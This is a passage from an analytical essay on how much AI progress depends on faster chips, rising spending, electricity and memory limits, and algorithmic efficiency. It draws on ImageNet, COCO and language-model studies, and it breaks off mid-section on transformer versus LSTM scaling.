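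A weaker point of the calculation is its assumption that nothing else would have changed. Laboratories might have bought more chips to make up for slower ones. They might also have bought fewer, because after five years a model of a given size would have needed 5.6 times as much hardware, and some models would no longer have been worth the money. If falling costs encouraged companies to spend more, the calculation understates what faster chips contributed. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

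Speed per dollar rose less than speed per chip because Nvidia's launch prices rose too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the improvement in computing power per dollar at about 30% a year. The Bank of Canada's *Measuring the AI Economy* allows a rough check. It estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw capacity grew by over 200%. If spending multiplied by 2.4 and capacity by 3, each dollar bought about 25% more capacity every year.

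### How much of a faster chip is due to density

In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, breaks down the improvement in the company's GPUs. His slide compares the K20X of 2012, which did 3.94 × 10¹² operations per second, with the H100, which does 4 × 10¹⁵. That is a thousandfold gain in about a decade. A later version of the slide, from the National Academies, adds the B200, which does 2 × 10¹⁶.

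| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats with fewer bits | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| More silicon per GPU | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Complex instructions save energy because a chip has to fetch and decode each instruction and collect the numbers it needs before it can calculate. On Dally's figures, this preparation takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5. Nvidia therefore introduced instructions that each multiply whole blocks of numbers. One of these uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, and the preparation adds only 22%. The gain comes from the design of the chip, so chips made with an older manufacturing process could use the same idea.

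Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The advertised speed of Nvidia's chips doubles only when half the values in a network are zero and the zeros follow a fixed pattern.

Nvidia's move from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre manufacturing contributed a factor of only 2.5, or about 10% a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 13% of the thousandfold gain. From the H100 to the B200, the manufacturing process contributed another factor of 1.2, while the new number format and the extra silicon each contributed a factor of two.

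These figures are for inference, which means running a trained model. Training usually needs more precise numbers and can't rely on sparsity in the same way. In 16-bit formats without sparsity, the H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly 250 times the K20X's speed. If the manufacturing process still accounts for a factor of 2.5, its share of the gain rises to about 17%.

Estimates also differ in how they divide the credit. The Next Platform attributes only a factor of 4 to number formats, because they went from 32 bits to 8, and a factor of 100 to architecture. Dally attributes a factor of 16 to number formats, because an 8-bit multiplication takes about a sixteenth of the energy of a 32-bit one. Both attribute a factor of 2.5 to the manufacturing process. As a chip designer, Nvidia has an interest in that factor being small.

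The 2.5 figure probably understates how much density contributed. The circuits that multiply blocks of numbers take up space, as does the SRAM that supplies them with data. Nvidia could fit more of both on a chip because newer processes made them smaller. On the old process, Nvidia would have needed a much larger chip or far fewer of these circuits.

One way to allow for this is to attribute the whole increase in density to the process. *Defying Moore*, a study of specialised AI chips, estimates that moving from 16 to 5 nanometres shrinks a circuit's area by a factor of about 5.3. Replacing Dally's 2.5 with 5.3 raises the process's share from 13% to 24%. Including the earlier step from 28 to 16 nanometres would raise it further.

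But extra transistors don't translate directly into speed, as the same study shows by keeping a chip's design and size constant and changing only the process. It divides a program's running time into a fraction b limited by memory bandwidth (how much data per second the chip can get from memory), a fraction c limited by arithmetic, and a fraction l limited by delays. If the new process speeds these up by factors of s_b, s_c and s_l, then

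speed-up = 1 / (b/s_b + c/s_c + l/s_l).

For large language models, the study uses b = 0.26, c = 0.64 and l = 0.10. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres makes room for 6.7 times as many arithmetic circuits, each 2.2 times as fast, so s_c is 14.5. Delays shrink by a factor of about 2.6. Memory bandwidth doesn't improve, because the memory is outside the chip and doesn't depend on the chip's process. The denominator is 0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6 ≈ 0.343, so the whole program runs only 2.9 times as fast, compared with the eightfold speedup expected from three generations of Moore's law.

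Nearly all the remaining time goes on memory. Even if arithmetic and delays took no time, the program would run at most 3.8 times as fast (1/0.26). The study argues for building specialised chips on the old 12-nanometre process, so a low figure supports its case. However, its model is reasonably accurate for real hardware. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, it predicted that Nvidia's A100 would be 2.0 times as fast as the older V100, and the measured speed-up was 1.7.

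Dally's 10% a year can stand as a low estimate of what the manufacturing process adds to chip speed. The high estimate credits it with the entire 1.41-fold yearly growth in Epoch's data. Removing the process would then have reduced the growth of training compute from 4.2 times a year to somewhere between 3.0 and 3.8 times. (This combines inference figures from one company with training figures from many, so the lower end of the effect is only approximate.)

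### Why density could matter more later

The other factors can't keep growing at these rates. Epoch AI finds that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. It also finds that training runs for the largest language models will reach that length around 2027. If training time then stops growing and the other two factors continue as before, training compute will grow by a factor of 1.41 × 1.69 = 2.4 a year, and faster chips will account for 40% of the growth instead of 27%.

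The number of chips depends on spending, which can't outgrow the economy forever. Suppose a company spends a fixed amount on chips every year and replaces each chip after five years. After the first five years, its total computing power grows exactly as fast as price-performance. Epoch estimates that price-performance improves by 30% a year, which would double the company's computing power every 2.6 years. If price-performance stops improving, the company's computing power stops growing.

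This is the best argument for the second premise, but it implies that the premise is false at present. Rapid growth in spending has made up for slow progress in chips, but spending can't keep growing that fast.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, estimates how much models would improve if the energy used each year stayed constant. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its data, and it falls towards a floor as training compute rises. Lu assumes that the excess loss above this floor is proportional to C^(−0.063), where C is compute, so halving it takes about 60,000 times as much compute. If efficiency doesn't improve, total compute after ten years is 11 times the starting amount, and the excess loss is 14% lower. If efficiency doubles every two years, total compute is about 90 times the starting amount, and the excess loss is 25% lower.

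Lu adds up the compute of all ten years as though a single model could use it. A laboratory that trains a new model from scratch each year has only that year's compute, so it would gain nothing if efficiency stayed constant. If anything, his formula understates the need for better efficiency.

On this argument, though, AI needs more work per joule, and increasing transistor density is only one way to get it. Lu divides efficiency into silicon, number formats, architecture and the systems that coordinate the chips, and notes that transistors are no longer the only source of gains. Efficiency could keep doubling for a while even if silicon stopped improving. Whether it could do so for decades is much less clear, because number formats can't go below one bit and the energy a chip wastes on preparation can't fall below zero.

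### A forecast that spending would run out

Within two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that AI would soon reach the limit of what anyone can pay. Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the most detailed version of this prediction in *AI and Compute*. They used OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and the price of renting Google's TPUs to calculate when the largest training run would become impossibly expensive.

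They estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost at least $1.65 million to train at those prices. The trend implied that a model would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, about $13 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than the GDP of the United States in June 2026. The supply of chips would run out even sooner, because by the end of 2025 one model would occupy every accelerator in every data center for three years.

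Cheaper computing would hardly have helped, with compute growing more than elevenfold a year. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, the date when the cost of compute passes American GDP would move only from June 2026 to May 2027.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the 3.4-month trend would break well before 2026 and might already have done so. They were right, since no one has trained a model that costs as much as the annual GDP of the United States. They also expected future progress to depend much more on better algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in computation, but those increases continued. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows four to five times a year, though it has little data on the most secretive companies after early 2025.

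Even at the slower growth rate, cost would still become a problem, but later. Lohn and Musser estimated that a very large model cost about $20 million in late 2021. If compute grows 4.17 times a year and a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, the cost of the largest model grows 3.2 times a year and would reach $1 trillion in about 2031.

### What holds back computing power in 2026

Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, close to 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. If total AI spending grew at that rate, it would exceed the world's current output in under nine years, so growth will have to slow well before then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake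 the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings.

The leading laboratories have been able to increase their computing power faster than the world's total because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. From then on they could grow only about as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that for them to keep quadrupling, the world would then have to more than double its spending on AI every year.

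Growth has already slowed somewhat across the industry. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. AI laboratories' computing budgets are still rising steeply. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. These sums cover serving customers and running experiments as well as training, so a single model doesn't necessarily cost tens of billions.

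Bigger projects also take longer. In the early days of deep learning, a laboratory could rent the GPUs it needed almost immediately. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a $3 billion investment requires a new data center, which takes one to two years to build, and that a $10 billion to $30 billion investment requires a very large data center or a power plant, which takes two to three years. Spending more than that requires expanding chip factories.

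**Power.** OpenAI's data-center capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Its computing power grew about fourfold a year over the same period, because the hardware also did about a third more computation per watt each year. Most of the growth therefore required new electricity supplies. Worldwide, AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to the state of New York.

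A shortage of power makes new manufacturing processes more valuable than one would expect from their density gains. TSMC's N2 process improves work per joule by 43% but density by only 15%, and a company with a fixed power supply would care much more about work per joule.

**Memory.** AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor, and the supply of this memory limits how many accelerators companies can build. In 2023 the most advanced kind cost about $120 per gigabyte, forty times as much as ordinary memory. According to the Asterisk essay, memory bandwidth had grown only 30-fold in 20 years, while processor speed had grown 90,000-fold. In the essay's most pessimistic scenario, training compute could at most triple by 2030.

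At the growth rates Epoch measured, training compute grows that much in about a year. The scenario was too pessimistic partly because engineers found ways to fetch data less often. FlashAttention, which reorganises one step of a language model's calculations, tripled the training speed of the early model GPT-2. But memory still limits many programs more than transistor density does, as in the *Defying Moore* calculation.

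The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, a sign that computing power is scarce. Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic caused the rise by buying so much capacity. Companies with enough money can still get more computing power, but they have to outbid others or wait for someone to build it.

In 2026, money, electricity, memory and the time it takes to build factories and data centers limit the growth of AI's computing power more than transistor density does. N2's extra density could plausibly make AI chips at most 15% faster by itself. If every AI chip sold became that much faster overnight, the gain would equal less than two months of growth at the current rate of 2.5 times a year. N2's improvement in energy efficiency would be worth almost five months of growth to a company that couldn't get more power. Density would matter much more if spending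 levelled off, but even then there would be other ways to get more computation from a dollar or a joule.

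## How much of computer vision's progress came from computing power

The third premise is that AI, and computer vision in particular, improves mainly because it uses more computing power. Vision is a good field for testing this because researchers have compared their programs on the same collection of photographs since 2010. According to the best available estimate, computing power accounts for roughly 30 to 50% of the improvement since 2012, better algorithms for about as much, and larger sets of training images for the rest. The premise therefore overstates the role of computing power, although vision would have improved a good deal less without the extra computation.

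### Early complaints about slow computers

Researchers suspected a shortage of computing power long before anyone could measure its effect. Frank Rosenblatt, who created the first neural networks, wrote in 1960 that as a network gains connections, "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive". In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that three-layer networks couldn't learn some simple functions, but that deeper networks might. Thompson and colleagues, who recount this history, write that much of the academic work stopped anyway because there wasn't enough computing power.

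Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that the human visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting an edge, to each point of a million-point image ten times a second, or 10¹⁰ point-operations per second. The PDP-10, a computer common in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million points. That is 6,250 point-operations per second, 1.6 million times slower than his estimate for human vision. Moravec lowered the gap to a factor of 100,000 because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of a picture. He blamed this gap for AI's disappointing progress and compared the field to early aviation, where flight was very hard without a strong enough engine.

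A reply from the same month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), is unsigned but filed under the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. Its author doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even on computers a billion times as powerful. The reply argued that if only speed was missing, Moravec should have been able to show a program that understood a single picture very slowly. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and he had already used several times that much computer time.

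That is a good argument about hand-written programs, but a program that learns to see has to process many images before it can understand one. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A PDP-10 executed about a million instructions per second, so it would have needed roughly 16,000 years, even if each instruction completed one operation. Slow computers kept researchers from finding out which ideas worked, and letting a program run longer on a single image would not have helped.

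Moravec later redid his estimate in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). Robot-vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that the computers used for AI and robotics still ran at a million instructions per second in the mid-1980s.

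AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest seemed to vindicate Moravec, but its success alone doesn't show how much computing power contributed. The winner of the 2010 contest used image features that people designed by hand, and its five best guesses missed the correct label for 28.2% of the images. AlexNet reduced this figure, called top-5 error, to 16.4%. GPUs made it practical to train such a large network, but AlexNet also had over a million labelled images to learn from and a better design than earlier networks.

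### What each gain in accuracy costs

Thompson and colleagues searched 1,058 papers for evidence of how accuracy depends on computation. For ImageNet, they defined performance as 1 divided by the top-1 error, the share of test images for which a model's top prediction is wrong. By this measure, a model with 10% error performs twice as well as one with 20% error.

Suppose that computation grows as performance to the power α. Then

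error ∝ computation^(−1/α),

and a graph of the logarithm of error against the logarithm of computation is a straight line with slope −1/α. Across 51 models the slope was −0.11, so α is about 9. Halving the error takes 2⁹ = 512 times as much computation. The 95% interval for α runs from 7 to 13.9, which means that the multiple could be anywhere from 128 to about 15,000.

In theory, the computation needed to train a model should rise steeply as its error falls. A model's typical error falls at best in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so halving the error takes at least four times as many examples. Deep learning works well when the network has more adjustable values than there are examples, so the network has to grow fourfold too. Training computation is proportional to the size of the network times the number of examples, so it rises at least 16-fold, the fourth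 power of the improvement. The gap between this and the measured ninth power suggests that better methods could save a lot of computation.

Thompson and colleagues based the ninth power on the number of operations a network needs for one pass, because few papers reported how much computation training had taken. A bigger network may also train on more images or for longer, in which case training compute grows faster than this measure. For 13 models, they could estimate training compute from the number of processors, their speed and the training time, and found an α of about 14. With so few models, the data are also consistent with an α of 9.

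Computation explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance. Newer models also tend to use more computation, so the correlation could partly reflect better methods. To check this, Thompson and colleagues added the year to the regression. The year explained another 12% of the variation, and the slope for computation didn't change. Three years of better algorithms improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in computation, which is equivalent to halving the computation needed about every 11 months.

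### The forecast for 5% error

The best ImageNet model at the time had a top-1 error of 11.5%. Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much computation and cost about $100 billion. This matches computation growing with the fourteenth power of the factor by which error falls, since (11.5/5)¹⁴ is about 116,000, while the ninth power gives about 1,800. They didn't expect anyone to pay for so much computation, and used the projection to show how much more efficient the field would have to become.

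ImageNet error has fallen a little since then. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) includes a very large model, ViT-e, with a top-1 error of about 9%, which is 27.6 percentage points below AlexNet's 37%. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that ImageNet accuracy has plateaued in recent years.

This looks like the stagnation that Thompson and colleagues warned about, but many of the labels are wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, a third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed no object from any category. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) puts the last figure at about 5%, based on new labels for 625 of the 1,000 categories. Typical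 mistakes, according to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), include a digital watch labelled "stopwatch" and a warplane labelled "projectile".

A model that always named an object actually in the picture would disagree with about 12% of the original labels. To get its official error down to 5%, a model would have to repeat at least seven of every twelve wrong labels. Beyond some point, a lower error therefore means that the model has learned the labellers' habits.

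But wrong labels account for only some of the remaining errors. The new labels raised top-1 accuracy by at most 1.2% for supervised models, which learn from labelled images, and by 5 to 6% for multimodal language models, which handle both text and images. Supervised models probably gained so little because they had learned to repeat some of the wrong labels and lost credit for those once the labels were corrected.

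Labeling errors also affect harder tests built from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that accepting corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy on one such test, ImageNet-Hard, from 42.5% to 53.0%.

Object detection is a better test of the forecast. A detection program draws a box around each object in a picture and names it, and the COCO benchmark scores the result from 0 to 100. Thompson and colleagues treated the shortfall from 100 as the error. The best score in their data was 53.3, an error of 46.7%. They estimated that the computation needed grows as about the fiftieth power of performance. At that rate, cutting the error to 34% would take millions of times as much computation and cost trillions of dollars.

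DINOv3 scored 66.1 in 2025, an error of 33.9%, without anyone spending trillions of dollars on it. The fiftieth-power relationship was a weak basis for a forecast because it came from 33 models and explained only 29% of the variation. Thompson and colleagues had also made their projections for progress "along current lines", and researchers changed their methods. DINOv3, for example, learned from a huge collection of unlabelled images.

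### Fewer operations for the same accuracy

Another way to separate the effects of algorithms and hardware is to fix the accuracy and count the operations that successive methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet's top-5 accuracy, which they measured as 79.1%. They trained newer networks from public code and counted the operations each one used to reach that accuracy. They calculated this total by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through it.

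| Network | Year | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet after four passes through the images instead of 90, and each pass took half as many operations. The computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months.

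Hernandez and Brown compared this 44-fold reduction in operations with the 11-fold gain that a doubling every two years would have produced over the same period. The two gains are separate and multiply, because better algorithms reduce the number of operations and faster chips make each operation cheaper. Together they would have cut the cost of reaching AlexNet's accuracy 484-fold.

Hernandez and Brown credit several inventions for the savings. Batch normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a convenient range during training, had earlier cut the operations needed to match one network by a factor of 14. Residual connections let information skip layers, which makes deep networks easier to train. Sparser designs leave out many of the connections between layers. Some of the savings came from choosing a better size. ResNet-50, a 2015 network, was larger than it needed to be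 to match AlexNet, and when they shrank it, it reached AlexNet's level with half the computation.

The 44-fold gain depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the newer networks' learning rate fell during training, which often multiplied the measured savings by two to four. But at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, they found that the computation needed halved every 17 months, which is almost the same pace.

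A measure like this can miss the most important progress. It shows how much less computation an old achievement now takes, but not how much more computation older methods would have needed to reach a new one. Hernandez and Brown think this second factor can be 100 or more, so 44 may greatly underestimate progress in algorithms. Thompson and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that algorithms save more computation on old targets than on the most advanced current ones.

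Even with the methods of 2019, which cut the computation needed 44-fold, the PDP-10 would have taken about 360 years to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the contributions of computation, data and algorithms together. They extended the data of Thompson and colleagues to 124 models and fitted a formula for top-1 accuracy. Apart from random noise, it is

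accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute),

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images).

Compute and the number of training images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at the top, so a model needs both enough computation and enough images to do well. The year stands for algorithmic progress.

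For AlexNet, both logarithms are zero and the year term vanishes, so the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. The true accuracy is about 63%. The next table shows the formula's predictions for other combinations with the same number of images.

| Predicted accuracy | AlexNet's compute | 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 | 60.7% | 75.0% |
| Methods of 2019 | 76.8% | 83.3% |

Seven years of better methods improved accuracy slightly more than a thousandfold increase in computation would have. Neither could substitute for more training images indefinitely. With AlexNet's training set and the methods of 2012, accuracy could not exceed 85.6%, the value of σ(D), no matter how much computation researchers used.

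The table also shows that the credit is hard to divide, because computation's contribution depends on the order in which the improvements are added. Adding computation first raises accuracy by 14.3 points, but adding it after the better methods raises accuracy by only 6.5. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order. In this example, computation gets (14.3 + 6.5)/2 = 10.4 of the 22.6 points, or 46%, and algorithms get 54%.

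For real pairs of models, they reported the following shares.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms mattered most in the early years, when everyone used the same 1.28 million images, and computation and data mattered more later. Across all the pairs Erdil and Besiroglu compared, algorithms account for 25 to 71% of the improvement and computation for 29 to 50%. The shares hardly changed when the researchers measured progress in log-odds, a scale on which gains near 100% accuracy count for more.

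They estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. This is fairly close to the 11 months implied by Thompson and colleagues, but the two estimates share much of their data. They also assumed that algorithms improved at a constant rate, because there were too few early models to test anything else.

Estimates of the halving time are very sensitive to the accuracy that one chooses as a target. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the computation needed to reach 60% halves every 7.7 months, and for 80% it halves every 6.7 months. For 88% it halves every 0.67 months, or about 20 days. Old methods could hardly reach 88% with any amount of computation, so new ones appear to save an almost unlimited amount. Anyone who quotes a halving time should therefore say which accuracy it refers to. (This problem affects the halving times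 much more than the Shapley shares, which don't depend on a fixed target.)

Moore's law contributed much less to computer vision's progress than computing power as a whole did. Computation accounts for 44% of the improvement in accuracy from AlexNet to ViT-e. If faster chips supplied about a quarter of the growth in computation, as they did for the largest AI models after 2018, they account for only about 11% of the improvement. Higher transistor density, the trend Moore's law describes, accounts for part of that 11%. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure for AI in general to vision, but even if faster chips had supplied half the growth, their share would still be small, at about 22%.

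### New methods on a network from 1989

The Shapley shares come from a formula and depend on the assumption that researchers would have invented the same methods with less computing power. An experiment on an old neural network shows more directly what algorithms can do without larger computers. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained the network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had fewer than 10,000 adjustable values and learned from 7,291 small greyscale images. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it and then updated its training method.

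The original data no longer seem to exist, so Karpathy shrank images from a later collection of digits. His copy of the old network misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 in the original. He then made several changes:

- A modern measure of error and a modern training procedure reduced the mistakes to 72.
- Shifting the training images by up to one pixel, so that the network saw more variety, reduced them to 43.
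- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, together with a simpler function inside the network, reduced them to 32.

The network made 61% fewer mistakes, though it stayed about the same size and used the same original images. The new methods needed 80 passes through the images instead of 23, so training would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation instead of three. Erdil and Besiroglu are therefore not quite right to cite the result as an improvement without additional compute. Still, a fourfold increase in computation reduces error by only about 14% under the ninth-power rule, and Karpathy found that running the old method for longer didn't help much.

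So researchers in 1989 could have built a network that made far fewer errors on the computers they had, if they had known how. They may have needed faster computers to find out. Karpathy could train the original network on his laptop in about 90 seconds, so he could test ideas quickly, while LeCun's group had to wait three days for a result.

Some modern methods didn't help at all. Karpathy tried a tiny version of the vision transformer, the design behind ViT-e, with about as many adjustable values and operations as the old network, and it did worse. The transformer's advantage depends at least partly on scale. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula counts the gains from such a method as algorithmic progress, although the method would have been of little use without the growth in computing power.

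### How much longer progress would take without Moore's law

The measured rates let us estimate how much the end of Moore's law would slow computer vision if nobody increased spending. If error follows the ninth-power rule, halving it takes nine doublings of effective compute. That would take 18 years if a dollar bought twice as much computation every two years and algorithms didn't improve. It would take 6.75 years if hardware didn't improve but algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months.

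Better hardware doubles effective compute 0.5 times a year, and better algorithms double it 12/9 = 1.33 times a year, for a total of 1.83 doublings a year. Halving the error takes nine doublings, or 9/1.83 = 4.9 years. With better algorithms alone, it would take 9/1.33 = 6.8 years, so losing Moore's law would add almost two years.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The next table uses Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate, Hernandez and Brown's slower one, and the upper end of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

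| Algorithms halve the computation needed every | Years to halve error with Moore's law | Years without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 4.9 | 6.75 | 38% |
| 16 months | 7.2 | 12 | 67% |
| 25 months | 9.2 | 18.75 | 104% |

The percentages in the last column depend only on how fast hardware improves relative to algorithms, not on the ninth power. With the fourteenth power, every time in the table would be 14/9 as long, but losing Moore's law would still delay progress by the same percentage.

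The calculation assumes that the cost of computation would otherwise halve every two years, which is faster than the recent improvement of about 30% a year. It also assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate even if computers stop improving, and that they reduce the computation needed for state-of-the-art results as much as for older targets. If researchers need ever more computation to test new methods, the delay would be longer than the table shows.

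These estimates of years are probably too low. AlexNet had an error of 37% in 2012. NoisyStudent, the 2019 model with an error of 11.5%, used over 500 times as many chip-days, which is about nine doublings. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed every nine months, seven years of progress adds the equivalent of 9.3 more. Under the ninth-power rule, 18.3 doublings should have reduced the error to about 9%, and the predicted error is even lower because NoisyStudent's chips were also much faster than AlexNet's. Either algorithms improved more slowly than the central estimate, or error had become harder to reduce, perhaps partly because of wrong labels.

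### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

ImageNet accuracy has levelled off, but larger vision models still do better on other tasks. One example is DINOv3, which is self-supervised, meaning it learns from images without labels, for instance by learning to describe different parts of the same picture consistently. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), its training set contained 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, about 1,300 times as many as AlexNet's. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) reports that the largest version has 6.7 billion adjustable values, compared with 1.1 billion in its predecessor, DINOv2.

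The extra size helped most with dense tasks, such as outlining objects or estimating distances, which need an answer for every part of an image. DINOv3 clearly outperformed earlier models trained on captioned images at these tasks, but it only roughly matched the best of them on tasks that need one answer for the whole image.

Scale alone had made models worse at dense tasks. When researchers trained models with more than about 300 million adjustable values for a long time, the models' descriptions of individual image patches deteriorated. Siméoni and colleagues solved this with a method called Gram anchoring. They take an earlier version of the model, whose patch descriptions were still good, record how similar its descriptions of every pair of patches are, and train the later version to preserve those similarities. This made a model with 6.7 billion values worthwhile. The result required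 both computation and better algorithms.

Siméoni and colleagues then trained smaller models to imitate the large one, a technique called distillation. One of these has about 300 million adjustable values, less than a twentieth as many as the large model, and performs almost as well on a variety of tasks. Training the large model took a lot of computation, but using the smaller ones takes much less.

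Models that learn from images and text together have grown too. Two recent ones, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs, and the largest version of Perception Encoder processed 86 billion. Siméoni and colleagues think the most important ingredients of such models are plentiful, high-quality data and substantial computing power.

It is harder to tell how much multimodal language models still improve at vision with scale, because they also improve through better language training and because ImageNet's original labels understate their accuracy by 5 to 6%. Measured against those labels, their progress would seem to level off while they were still getting better at recognising objects.

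## Whether better algorithms can make up for slower hardware

If computing power stopped growing, algorithms would probably keep improving, but more slowly than most published estimates suggest. Some of the largest gains in efficiency appear only in models that use a lot of training compute, and researchers need computing power to find new methods. So the fourth premise, that better algorithms will not fill the gap, is probably true. However, in a recent experiment with a fixed amount of computation, the methods and data of 2019 to 2025 doubled the efficiency of language models about every 18 months, slightly faster than Moore's law.

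### The 22,000-fold estimate

Most of the evidence concerns language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for 231 of them from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They fitted a formula for the loss, or prediction error:

loss = A / (effective size)^α + B / (effective data)^β.

Size is the number of adjustable values in the model, and data is the amount of text it learns from. "Effective" means multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. A 2020 model therefore counts as larger than a 2015 model with the same number of adjustable values. The growth of this factor measures algorithmic progress.

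Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, so the two growth rates together show how fast the required compute fell. It halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Ho and colleagues extended their results over 2014 to 2023 and estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold. Such totals are very sensitive to the halving time. A halving time of exactly 8.4 months would give only about 7,400-fold over nine years.

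Ho and colleagues themselves called the extrapolation naive. Their data don't show even a 10,000-fold gain, and they warned that some new methods might help only large models. They attributed just 5 to 40% of the improvement in performance to algorithms, and the rest to larger models and datasets.

### Small gains in small models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablation experiments, in which they trained small versions of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with modern components replaced by older ones. A component's saving is the extra computation the altered model needs to reach the same loss.

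Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The group also compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design before 2017, which reads a text one piece at a time. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, so combining gains measured separately exaggerates the total effect.

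Gundlach and colleagues used earlier research to estimate the gains from some other inventions. They put the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text, at about 2×. Better training text might contribute as much as 3×, and better ways of splitting text into pieces about 1.6×. Multiplying the gains gives 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76. The 22,000 figure is about 290 times as large.

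### How the transformer's lead grows

The group then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

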